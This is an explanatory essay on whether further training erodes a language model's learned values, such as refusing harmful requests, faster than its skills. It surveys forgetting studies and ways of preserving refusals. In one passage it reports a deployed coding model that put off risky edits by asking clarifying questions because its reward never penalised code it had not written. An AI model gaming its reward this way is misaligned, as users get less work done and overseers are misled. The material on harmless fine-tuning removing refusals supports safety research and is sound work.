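# Do capabilities outlast values when AI models are trained further?

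## What it means for a skill or a value to last

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Almost everything it can do or tends to do comes from training, a long series of small adjustments to the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another). Developers train models in stages, and every stage adjusts the same weights, so a later stage can damage what the model learned in an earlier one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For decades they studied it mostly as a loss of skill, in which a network learns a second task and gets worse at the first.

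Developers train language models to perform tasks, but also to refuse dangerous requests, admit ignorance and follow written rules. If later training erodes these habits faster than it erodes skill, repeated training leaves a model about as able as before but less well behaved. If habits and skill fade together, the model's declining performance gives developers at least some warning.

### How developers train a model, and why they go on

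Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model can write fluently and draw on wide knowledge, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Midtraining comes next and uses a smaller, more selective set of documents. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as a bridge between pretraining and later training, and say developers use it to improve a model's mathematics, coding or handling of long texts. Midtraining can also teach values. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, study a version in which the documents set out rules or motives meant to guide the model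 later.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers add character training, which is meant to give the model stable traits, often drawn from a written constitution. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the whole sequence as a move from generic to specific, with broad abilities coming early and particular behaviour late.

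The stages differ greatly in size. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every step in making an open family of models. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and midtrained them on 100 billion. For the larger model, all training before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total.

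Developers usually fine-tune a finished model, because its knowledge stops at the date of its training data and pretraining again is too expensive to do often. Businesses also want models that fit their own work. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large example. Cursor, which makes a code editor, took Kimi K2.5, a model that another company had released, and trained it further on mostly code, then gave it a short round of SFT and applied RL on programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining a deployed Cursor model on its users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours.

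Some model updates are not further training in this sense. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. But OpenAI says it applies post-training to a pretrained base model. An update made that way replaces the earlier SFT and RL instead of adding to them, so it doesn't test whether their effects last.

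### Skill and value

A capability, or skill, is what a model can do when it tries, such as solving an equation or recalling a date. A value, or disposition, is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways, such as refusing, telling the truth or following a rule. The word "value" implies nothing about inner experience. Researchers who measure models make much the same distinction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts capabilities with "propensities" and covers 28 of them, from risk aversion to benevolence. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts its tests partly by whether they measure what a model can do under ideal prompting or what it does by default.

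The distinction between a skill and a value is clear in theory but hard to observe in a model. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety test because it refuses to write malware. Suppose CodeBot can write malware, as a good programmer usually can. An evaluator who asks for it sees only a refusal. A model that had learned to refuse but had never learned to program would give the same reply, so the refusal is evidence about the value but almost no evidence about the skill.

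Suppose CodeBot is trained for six more months and then asked for a program. If it writes one that works, it has lost the refusal and kept the skill. If the program is broken, the refusal is gone, but the skill may be gone too, or the model may be writing bad code deliberately, which would be a disposition rather than a loss of skill. If CodeBot still refuses, the evaluator learns nothing about whether it could have complied. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle the matter either, because refusal and programming skill are stored in the same weights and, as Oxford AIGI stresses, no barrier separates them.

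The same confusion arises in real products. Jackson and colleagues noticed at one point that their model was making fewer and fewer edits to users' code. The model was putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. A chart of edits would have looked the same if the model had been losing the ability to edit.

Evaluators can partly separate the two properties by designing tests in which only one of them can affect the result. To measure a skill, they can ask for a harmless program that needs the same techniques, so that the model has no reason to decline. To measure a value, they can make the task so easy that a lack of skill cannot limit the result. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) built their tests of propensities this way in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*.

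They also express mathematically the difference between an ability and a propensity, which matters when counting what a model loses in further training. The standard model of ability gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the product. Success is then likely only when θ, now the strength of the propensity, lies between b₁ and b₂, so too much is as bad as too little. Refusal fits this pattern, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a list of harmful requests but is useless. The refusal rate on harmful requests could stay at 95 per cent through further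 training even though the model no longer did what the developer wanted, which was to refuse those requests and answer the others.

### The question, and a way to count

When a model that has acquired a skill and a value is trained further, does it keep a larger share of the skill than of the value, other things being equal? The well-known argument that capabilities generalise further than alignment concerns how a model behaves in new situations, not how later training changes it. For example, a model could be honest in every unfamiliar situation and still lose that honesty in the next round of fine-tuning.

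"Share" needs a definition. A model that has never had a lesson in some property will usually score something on a test of it, by guessing or from general knowledge, and that score is the floor. Retention is the part of the gain above the floor that remains:

R = (after − floor) / (before − floor)

R is 1 if the model has lost none of the skill or value, and 0 if it is back at the floor, which is the level of a model that was never taught it. A hypothetical example shows how much the floor matters.

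| | Before | After | Floor | Drop in points | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths score | 80 | 76 | 70 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Refusal rate | 95 | 70 | 5 | 25 | 0.72 |

Teaching added 10 points to the maths score, of which 4 were later lost, and 90 points to the refusal rate, of which 25 were lost. Refusal is much more fragile if we measure the raw drop, but it is sturdier if we measure the share of the gain that remains, which is about 72% for refusal and 60% for maths.

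Which ranking is right depends on the question. Thede and colleagues score each change relative to the starting model, with no floor. On their scale, the maths result (down 5 per cent) would fall on the boundary between "minor" and "moderate", and the refusal result (down 26 per cent) would count as "catastrophic". That is the sensible reading for someone about to deploy the model, because a model that has stopped refusing a quarter of harmful requests is a problem whatever its floor was. Retention measures only how well the training held.

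Retention is also easy to get wrong. The floor and starting score in maths are only 10 points apart, so a two-point error in the later maths score changes R by 0.20, which is enough to reverse the ranking again. The same error changes R for refusal by about 0.02. The choice of floor can also reverse the ranking. If the untaught model scored below about 65 in maths instead of 70, maths would rank as better retained.

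A good floor therefore requires a control model. Baines and colleagues midtrained one group of models on documents about a set of rules and a control group on the same amount of unrelated text, then put both through the same later stages. The control has to go through the later stages too, because fine-tuning can produce a high score on its own. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the rules, both groups ended up following those five fully, so a high final score was not evidence that anything from midtraining had lasted.

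### Gone, or only hidden

Even a sound retention figure of zero doesn't show whether a behaviour was erased or suppressed. In erasure, further training removes the basis of the behaviour from the weights. In suppression, the basis remains but something else keeps the behaviour from showing. The difference matters in practice because a user may be able to elicit a suppressed skill for writing malware, and a developer may be able to restore a suppressed habit of refusal with little effort.

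One way to tell them apart is to teach the lost skill or value again and measure how much training it takes. The reduction in training compared with the first time is called the savings. If a developer needed 10,000 examples to teach a model to refuse and 500 to bring the refusal back, the savings are 95 per cent. This test also needs a control, because any model can learn some behaviours quickly. If an untaught model also learns to refuse from 500 examples, the quick recovery isn't evidence that anything survived.

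### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison would install the skill and the value at the same stage of training, with similar amounts of data. It would then apply the same further training to both, score them on comparable measures, and check whether anything that seems lost is only suppressed. Few experiments come close to meeting all these conditions.

Comparisons of released models most obviously fail to match the training stage and the amount of data. A released model learns much of its mathematics from trillions of tokens of pretraining and most of its refusals from a small number of examples at the end. If the refusals fade first, this may be because they are values or because the model had far less practice at them. Baines and colleagues came closer to a match. They used midtraining to teach both the rules and an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends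 in a double semicolon and there is a third truth value called Perhaps. For the largest model, the two sets of documents were about the same size. But the team taught the language and the rules in separate experiments and followed each with different fine-tuning.

Skills and values are hard to measure in comparable ways. A fall in a maths score can mean that the model can no longer solve some problems, or that it solves them less dependably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the second case with a made-up model that used to solve nine tasks out of ten on every attempt and now solves the same nine only on some attempts, so its capability, in the strict sense, is intact. A refusal rate, however, measures how dependably the model refuses. Giving the model many tries at each maths problem but only one at each harmful request therefore biases the comparison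 in favour of the skill.

The choice of test items can skew the result in the same way. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that likes red and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight bias toward red produces a wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does. Likewise, a small shift in a model's disposition to refuse will look like a large loss on a test full of borderline requests, but may not show up on a test of blatant ones.

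Giving a skill and a value the same further training is not enough to compare them fairly, because one dataset can be neutral towards the skill and opposing towards the value. Training is neutral towards a value when its data and rewards neither support nor contradict it, and opposing when they favour breaking it. Oxford AIGI imagines a model called CodeBot that learns from user satisfaction. Users push back on its refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons, and the model learns to give way, but nothing in that process works against its ability to program. Training can also oppose a value indirectly, since training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce bad behaviour of many kinds, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

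The main experiment by Baines and colleagues shows how far the two kinds of training can differ. Their models act as clerks who assign crews to trading voyages in a fictional world, either by the rules of a charter or by lowest price. After midtraining on the charter, the largest model received 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which both principles led to the same choice, which is close to neutral training. On new cases where the principles disagreed, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the examples favoured the cheaper crew against the charter, it followed the charter 13 per cent of the time.

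When asked about the charter in conversation, the two versions of the model described and endorsed it about equally. The 164 examples trained the model only against following the rules, and no part of the fine-tuning rewarded it for misstating them. The result therefore doesn't show that a skill (knowing the rules) outlasts a value (following them).

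## Ordinary fine-tuning: refusals and skills measured before and after

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that developers can weaken a chat model's refusals without meaning to. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples made models readier to answer harmful requests and, more surprisingly, that fine-tuning on harmless examples did too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites this work and a study by Chen and colleagues (2024) for what has become the standard picture, in which an aligned model gives harmful answers to almost no harmful requests until harmless fine-tuning sharply raises the rate. The rise is sometimes complete after as few as 100 examples.

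Later researchers have confirmed the effect on newer models and other kinds of data, but found that it varies much more than the earlier work suggested. The harm rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) can range from under one per cent to two thirds, depending on which harmless data the developer uses and how they run the training.

### The same refusals, different harmless data

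In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a model to refuse harmful requests themselves, so they knew exactly what safety training it had received. They trained Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on 10,000 safety examples. Half paired a harmful request with a refusal. The other half used innocent requests that sounded harmful, to keep the model from refusing everything. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one of three harmless tasks and averaged its harm rate over three sets of harmful requests.

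| Further training | Examples | Harm rate afterwards (%) | Score on the new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 5,000 | 6.2 | 95.4 |
| Writing Python code | 10,000 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Solving maths problems | 5,000 | 66.0 | 24.8 |

The refusal training was identical in all three cases, yet the harm rate after maths was more than ten times the rate after film reviews. One possible reason is that the film-review task requires only a label, positive or negative, while maths and code train the model to write long, helpful answers, though Alssum and colleagues did not test this explanation.

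Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, started instead from models that their makers had already aligned. Like Alssum and colleagues, they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. After training on the same collection of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to between 34 and 39 per cent of requests, depending on the test set. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, did so for 39 to 46 per cent. Training Llama on medical questions or general instructions had about the same effect as maths, with harm rates of 33 to 40 per cent. Asif and Amiri don't list the models' harm rates before fine-tuning beside these results, but Llama started at 7 per cent in a separate run. Their task scores need some caution, because "exact match" on maths is higher than "accuracy", although they define exact match as the stricter measure.

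Ordinary fine-tuning may weaken refusal even when the data is harmless, because every example shows a request followed by a helpful answer and none shows a refusal. He and colleagues (2024) selected harmless examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model, and found that fine-tuning on them degraded safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) goes further, using harmless requests rewritten so that an aligned model refuses them at first, each paired with an ordinary answer. Training on these pairs directly counters the habit of refusing, even though no example contains anything harmful. Some of the loss that researchers call forgetting may therefore be the model learning from the data that requests get answers.

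After harmless fine-tuning, both teams tested the model's skill only on the task it had just been trained on. Setting a harm rate of 66 per cent beside a maths score of 24.8 per cent therefore compares an old habit with a new skill. These experiments don't show whether the model's older skills also declined.

### Many skills and habits under the same training

Thede and colleagues measured that other half. Their CapTrack suite, adapted from 28 existing benchmarks, covers ability, default behaviour and how reliably a model carries out instructions, for example whether it keeps to a format or remembers what it agreed to earlier in a conversation. They tested seven released assistants from three families: Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4, 14 and 80 billion parameters), Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion).

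Each model was trained further for legal or medical work, in a single pass through the data. For SFT, the team used 60,000 examples, half from the specialist field and half general. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), they used 126,000 examples, each with a better and a worse answer to the same request. DPO makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages large changes. Some models were trained with SFT and then DPO.

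The table shows changes after SFT on the legal data, relative to each model's starting score and averaged within each family. Where Thede and colleagues describe a result without giving a figure, the table has a description instead of a number.

| What the test measures | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, maths and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Accuracy in other languages | up to −29.4% | largely unaffected | clear loss |
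| Following explicit instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Responding to incomplete prompts | −17.5% | −54.9% | unaffected |
| Covering the main points of an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Thede and colleagues stress that the biggest falls are in default behaviour, but they warn against reading every such change as damage. Answers became shorter and plainer, possibly because the models had picked up the style of the new examples, and some users, such as a law firm, might prefer that style.

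Gemma's 54.9 per cent loss, the largest in the table, is odder still. The team made incomplete prompts by cutting the last 100 tokens from long texts, which removed the question at the end, and counted how often the model attempted a response instead of refusing. The loss means that Gemma refused far more often after SFT, which is the opposite of what Qi and colleagues had found. Refusing may also be quite sensible when the question is missing.

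The figures Thede and colleagues quote for plainly unsafe requests are for DPO, which lowered refusal by 7.1 per cent in Llama and 1.1 per cent in Qwen. DPO also lowered scores on the multilingual tests by about 9 per cent, so in percentage terms at least one skill declined more than refusal did.

The skill losses are easy to miss if a developer runs only a few tests. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 per cent higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7 per cent higher on a test of following instructions, but its multilingual score dropped by 16.4 per cent.

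These results don't show that skills consistently outlast values. How well a property lasted often depended more on the model family than on whether it was a skill or a value. Qwen kept most of its habits and skills, while Llama lost a good deal of both. Model size made no consistent difference, but the training method mattered a great deal. When the team matched SFT and DPO for data size, subject mix and learning rate, the average loss was 12.7 per cent under SFT and 2.7 per cent under DPO.

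One finding does favour the idea that habits can change while skills remain. Thede and colleagues report that many models whose default behaviour had drifted strongly still did about as well as before on ability tests when prompted appropriately. The DPO stage they added at the end also reduced or reversed several losses. Llama's deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent, and its coverage of the main points went from 14.1 per cent below the starting level to 4.8 per cent above it. But that stage used 126,000 examples, which is a lot of further training, and the team cautions that a restored score could come from padding or some other superficial change.

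The relative scale also makes the same fall look smaller on tests where the model started with a higher score. A five-point fall is a loss of 5.6 per cent for a model that starts at 90 and 12.5 per cent for one that starts at 40. Comparing a refusal loss with a language loss is therefore risky, even within one experiment.

### How much of the safety training survives

None of these figures is a retention score as defined earlier, because that requires a floor, the score of a model that never had safety training. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) incidentally provide such a floor in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They tested which safety examples are most useful to mix into fine-tuning data. To check that their answer held across models, they fine-tuned both the base version of Llama 3 and Meta's finished assistant, Llama 3 Instruct.

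With 50 randomly chosen safety examples in the mix, the base model ended with an average harm score of 2.09, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe). The assistant ended at 1.28. The base model is a good control because it went through the same fine-tuning. What is missing is the assistant's score before fine-tuning, but that cannot have been lower than 0, which puts a lower limit on retention:

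R ≥ (1.28 − 2.09) / (0 − 2.09) ≈ 0.39

So the assistant kept at least 39 per cent of the advantage its earlier training gave it. When the fine-tuning data included 100 safety examples, the scores were 1.80 and 0.83, and the minimum kept rose to 54 per cent. The true figures could be much higher. If the assistant had already scored 1.28 before fine-tuning, it would have lost nothing.

The calculation has two weaknesses. Meta's assistant differs from the base model in much more than safety training, so some of the gap may come from general post-training. The few added safety examples may also have helped the assistant more than the base model by restoring behavior it had already learned. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary fine-tuning completely erases a model's safety training. Pham and colleagues don't report comparable before-and-after scores for older skills,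 so the same calculation can't be done for skills.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

If refusals faded whenever a model learned something new, developers would have to choose between updating a model and keeping it safe. Alssum and colleagues tested this with methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. The table shows the results of applying some of these methods during the maths training.

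| Method | What it draws on | Harm rate (%) | Maths score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 250 stored safety examples | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | 250 stored safety examples | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | the aligned model's internal states on the maths data | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | an estimate of how much each weight matters to safety | 44.8 | 23.8 |

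Dark Experience Replay keeps a small store of harmful requests, along with the scores that the aligned model gave to each possible next token before the maths training began. During that training, it minimises

task loss + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

where z is the stored set of scores for a request x, f(x) is what the model produces now, and λ sets how heavily a departure counts. The model is free to change its handling of maths but pays a price for changing its handling of those 250 requests. The protection carried over to test requests outside the store.

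A-GEM is more revealing about whether maths and refusal really conflict. At each step it works out which way the maths examples would push the weights (g) and which way the stored safety examples would push them (s). If the two pull against each other, it removes the conflicting part of the maths update:

g ← g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

Removing the part of fine-tuning that damaged refusals lowered the maths score by 2.2 points on a test of 500 problems, a difference small enough to be chance. It did not lower scores on film reviews or the main code test. If learning maths depended on damaging refusals, the maths score should have fallen much further. In this setting, learning the skills and preserving refusals were mostly compatible.

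Learning without Forgetting did nearly as well on safety without any stored safety examples. It kept the model's internal states on the maths problems close to those of the aligned model, which somewhat lowered the maths score. Elastic Weight Consolidation, one of the best-known defences against forgetting, did badly. It left the harm rate at 44.8 per cent after maths training, and in the code experiment it limited the code score to 8.5 per cent, against 20.7 per cent with plain fine-tuning.

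In a harder version of the experiment, Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of the maths data with harmful examples. Plain fine-tuning then gave a harm rate of 76.7 per cent, and replaying 50 stored safety examples reduced it to 3.5 per cent.

Pham and colleagues found that teaching a model to refuse also takes few examples. Their main runs appear to start from the base version of Llama 2, so they show a model acquiring refusals, not keeping them. When they trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions alone, the model gave unsafe answers to roughly 58 per cent of adversarially worded requests. Adding 250 random safety examples cut this to about 14 per cent, and adding 1,000 cut it to 7 per cent. Examples that showed a clear refusal of a harmful request worked best. If a few hundred examples can teach a model much of this behaviour, it is less surprising that a few dozen can maintain it.

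Asif and Amiri instead penalised changes along the internal directions they linked to refusal. In one series of runs on Llama 3.1 8B, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 cut the harm rate from 41 to 12 per cent and lowered the task score from 78.1 to 77.2 per cent. After ordinary maths training with their method, harm rates were 3.5 to 5 per cent in Llama and 5 to 7 per cent in Gemma.

Training settings also matter, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness climbs to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and suggests a lower rate as a simple remedy. Alssum and colleagues used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while Thede and colleagues ran SFT at 1 × 10⁻⁶, fifty times lower. This difference may help explain why the two teams describe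 such different amounts of damage, although LoRA usually calls for a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

The first steps of fine-tuning may be especially risky. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a safeguard that limits how far fine-tuning can move a model from its aligned version. The limit has no effect at the start, when the two versions are identical, so a few large steps could break the alignment. The remedy was to raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

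A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but it also reduces how much the model learns. Thede and colleagues varied the rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ in LoRA runs on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. At higher rates, the model learned more law but lost more of everything else. They found the same trade-off when they blended the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. Replay looks better because it protects one chosen behaviour and leaves the rest of the model free to change. But it only works with the right data. Half of Thede and colleagues' SFT mix was general examples, and when they removed those, some losses grew and others shrank.

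Training settings can also undermine the safety examples. According to *AsFT* (2025), two methods that mix safety data into fine-tuning worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harm rose rapidly outside it. A method that preserves refusals in one training run may therefore fail in another that uses a different learning rate. *AsFT* proposes a competing method, so its choice of comparison deserves some suspicion, but the finding is plausible.

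Protecting a model's refusals can also make it refuse harmless requests. In the runs with a tenth of harmful data, the model trained with Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. The plainly fine-tuned model refused 1.3 per cent, since it answered almost anything. Learning without Forgetting had an equally low harm rate to Dark Experience Replay and refused 3.0 per cent, but its harm rate jumped from 2.7 to 55.6 per cent when the share of harmful data rose from a tenth to a fifth. Pham and colleagues also saw needless refusals increase as they added safety examples. A low harm rate alone is therefore weak evidence that the value has survived.

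Despite these drawbacks, the replay results are strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to erode refusals. Much of the damage reported in this literature comes from fine-tuning done without any measures to preserve them.

### What before-and-after scores leave open

The models in these tests learned their refusals and their skills through very different training. In the work of Alssum and colleagues, the model learned to refuse from 10,000 examples it saw just before the maths training, while its general knowledge came from the whole of pretraining. None of these teams taught a comparable new skill alongside the refusals. Thede and colleagues compared many more properties, but they used released assistants whose makers have not disclosed their post-training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much training contributed to each score.

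The difference in history doesn't explain everything, because learning a skill early and from a great deal of data doesn't always protect it. Models get most of their command of foreign languages from pretraining, yet multilingual accuracy was among the abilities that declined most in CapTrack.

Unequal practice during the further training also complicates the comparison between refusals and skills. The general half of the SFT mix that Thede and colleagues used covered coding, reasoning, general knowledge and chat, so the models practised many of the skills they were later tested on. Their description of the mix mentions no refusals. In the plain fine-tuning runs of Alssum and colleagues, the models practised no refusals, and adding a small amount of refusal practice prevented most of the loss. Showing whether refusal is unusually fragile or just lacked practice would require the same experiment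 on a skill that was equally neglected.

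## How much skill is lost in continued training

Skills also fade when further training doesn't cover them. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, in networks far smaller than today's. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples and does nothing to preserve what those examples leave out.

Researchers usually measure skill loss by running benchmarks before and after the training and comparing the average scores. These averages can hide losses, because a model that forgets ten facts and learns ten others gets the same score as a model that hasn't changed.

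### Counting forgotten answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models question by question instead. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards. On multiple-choice tests some of these changes are luck, so they subtract the share that guessing would produce:

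forgetting = (share right before and wrong after) − (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

Here a and b are the accuracy before and after, and k is the number of options. If a model scores 60 per cent both times on four-option questions, guessing accounts for about 5 points. The correction doesn't account for questions that a model gets right only on some attempts, which can flip from right to wrong with no change in the model. Repeating the test with several random seeds, as Harmon and colleagues advise, helps.

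They applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, comparing each model before and after a stage of training that a developer had actually used. They call forgetting low if it affects fewer than 10 per cent of questions, moderate up to 20 per cent and high beyond that. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses in general knowledge and questions about culture. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting, except on culture, where it was high. It also brought large gains in maths and logic. A small amount of reasoning training caused very little forgetting in finished assistants. Larger models generally forgot less.

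Continual-learning experiments had suggested much greater losses of skill. Harmon and colleagues rate most earlier studies of sequential fine-tuning as showing high forgetting, including one by Luo and colleagues in which scores on a standard knowledge test fell by about 10 per cent. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that aligned models lost general ability, instruction following and safety when trained on one new task after another in the TRACE benchmark.

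The breadth of the training data probably explains part of the difference. The OpenThinker models, which learned to reason from a broad mixture of data, showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrower mixture, showed consistently high forgetting. A selection effect also plays a part, because developers release the models that turned out well. Even "low" forgetting can mean that a model now fails one in eleven questions on a test.

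Some of the measured loss came from the form of the models' answers rather than from lost knowledge. One model trained on code would answer a question about a US president and then continue with a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract. Another replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option. Harmon and colleagues accept that their score can reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

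### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distance

The training method may matter as much as the data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either SFT or RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six benchmarks of older abilities. With RL, the older scores hardly moved as the model improved at the new task. With SFT, the same improvement came with substantial forgetting, and in maths even small gains came with marked drops in the older scores.

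To explain the gap, they looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the new task. KL divergence expresses how different two sets of probabilities are:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here x is a question from the new task, and the sum runs over every possible answer y. π₀ is the probability of an answer under the starting model, and π is its probability after training. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when training makes a previously common answer rare. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over the questions in the new task, so they need no data from older tasks.

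Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the starting model gives each of them half the time. If training doesn't change the split, the divergence is 0. If training pushes the model to give the first answer 99 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 1.6, although the model is no more accurate than before. SFT can cause this shift whenever its examples happen to favour one answer. RL rewards both answers equally and reweights what the model already writes, so it tends to end up near the starting model.

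The strongest evidence comes from a toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights changed accounted for between 34 and 58 per cent. They also worked out which set of correct labels would keep the divergence as small as possible. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did, so RL does not inherently protect against forgetting.

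In the language models, the curve accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. That is still a strong relationship, but it comes from one fairly small model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a counterexample, in which an RL-trained model kept more of its earlier skill than an SFT-trained one despite a larger KL divergence.

Other work supports the broader idea that examples do more damage when they conflict with what the model would have written. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the harm to places where the model confidently predicts one token and the example has another. Leaving those tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on worked examples written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma 3 than in another Qwen model.

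### Is fine-tuning really so destructive?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from badly chosen settings. They repeated experiments by Howard Chen and colleagues on two Llama models, first with the original SFT settings and then with a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per update). The table shows, in percentage points, the change on the new task followed by the average change on five older ones.

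| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

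In the first row, a 33-point drop disappears and the model also learns the new task better. RL still has an advantage in the smaller model, but far less of one than it appeared to have under the original settings.

This is compatible with the KL result, since Joshi and colleagues don't report KL divergence, and a lower learning rate may well keep a model's outputs closer to where they started. They did measure how far the weights moved, and found no noticeable difference between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. Shenfeld and colleagues also found weight movement to be a poor predictor of forgetting.

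Gentle training settings don't always prevent skill loss. When Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on US bar exam questions, the best SFT run they could find raised its score by 23.3 points but lowered its score on older tests by 9.9. Training the model on its own outputs raised the bar exam score by 26.7 points, lowered the older scores by 5.4, and worked across a wider range of learning rates. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) reports that low learning rates also require substantially more training steps. Marek and colleagues could use high rates with almost no forgetting by mixing in text that the model had generated itself, unless the model had little spare capacity left.

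### Skills and refusals in the same runs

Joshi and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of older abilities, so their results let us directly compare skills and refusals under the same further training. These are the Qwen model's scores, in per cent, after the SFT runs that best balanced new learning against retention.

| Test | Before | After science training | After bar exam training |
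|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (multiple choice) | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 64.2 | 50.4 |
| Writing code | 60.1 | 65.9 | 45.4 |
| Solving maths problems | 72.3 | 70.2 | 52.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 77.2 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21.5 | 18.0 | 10.7 |

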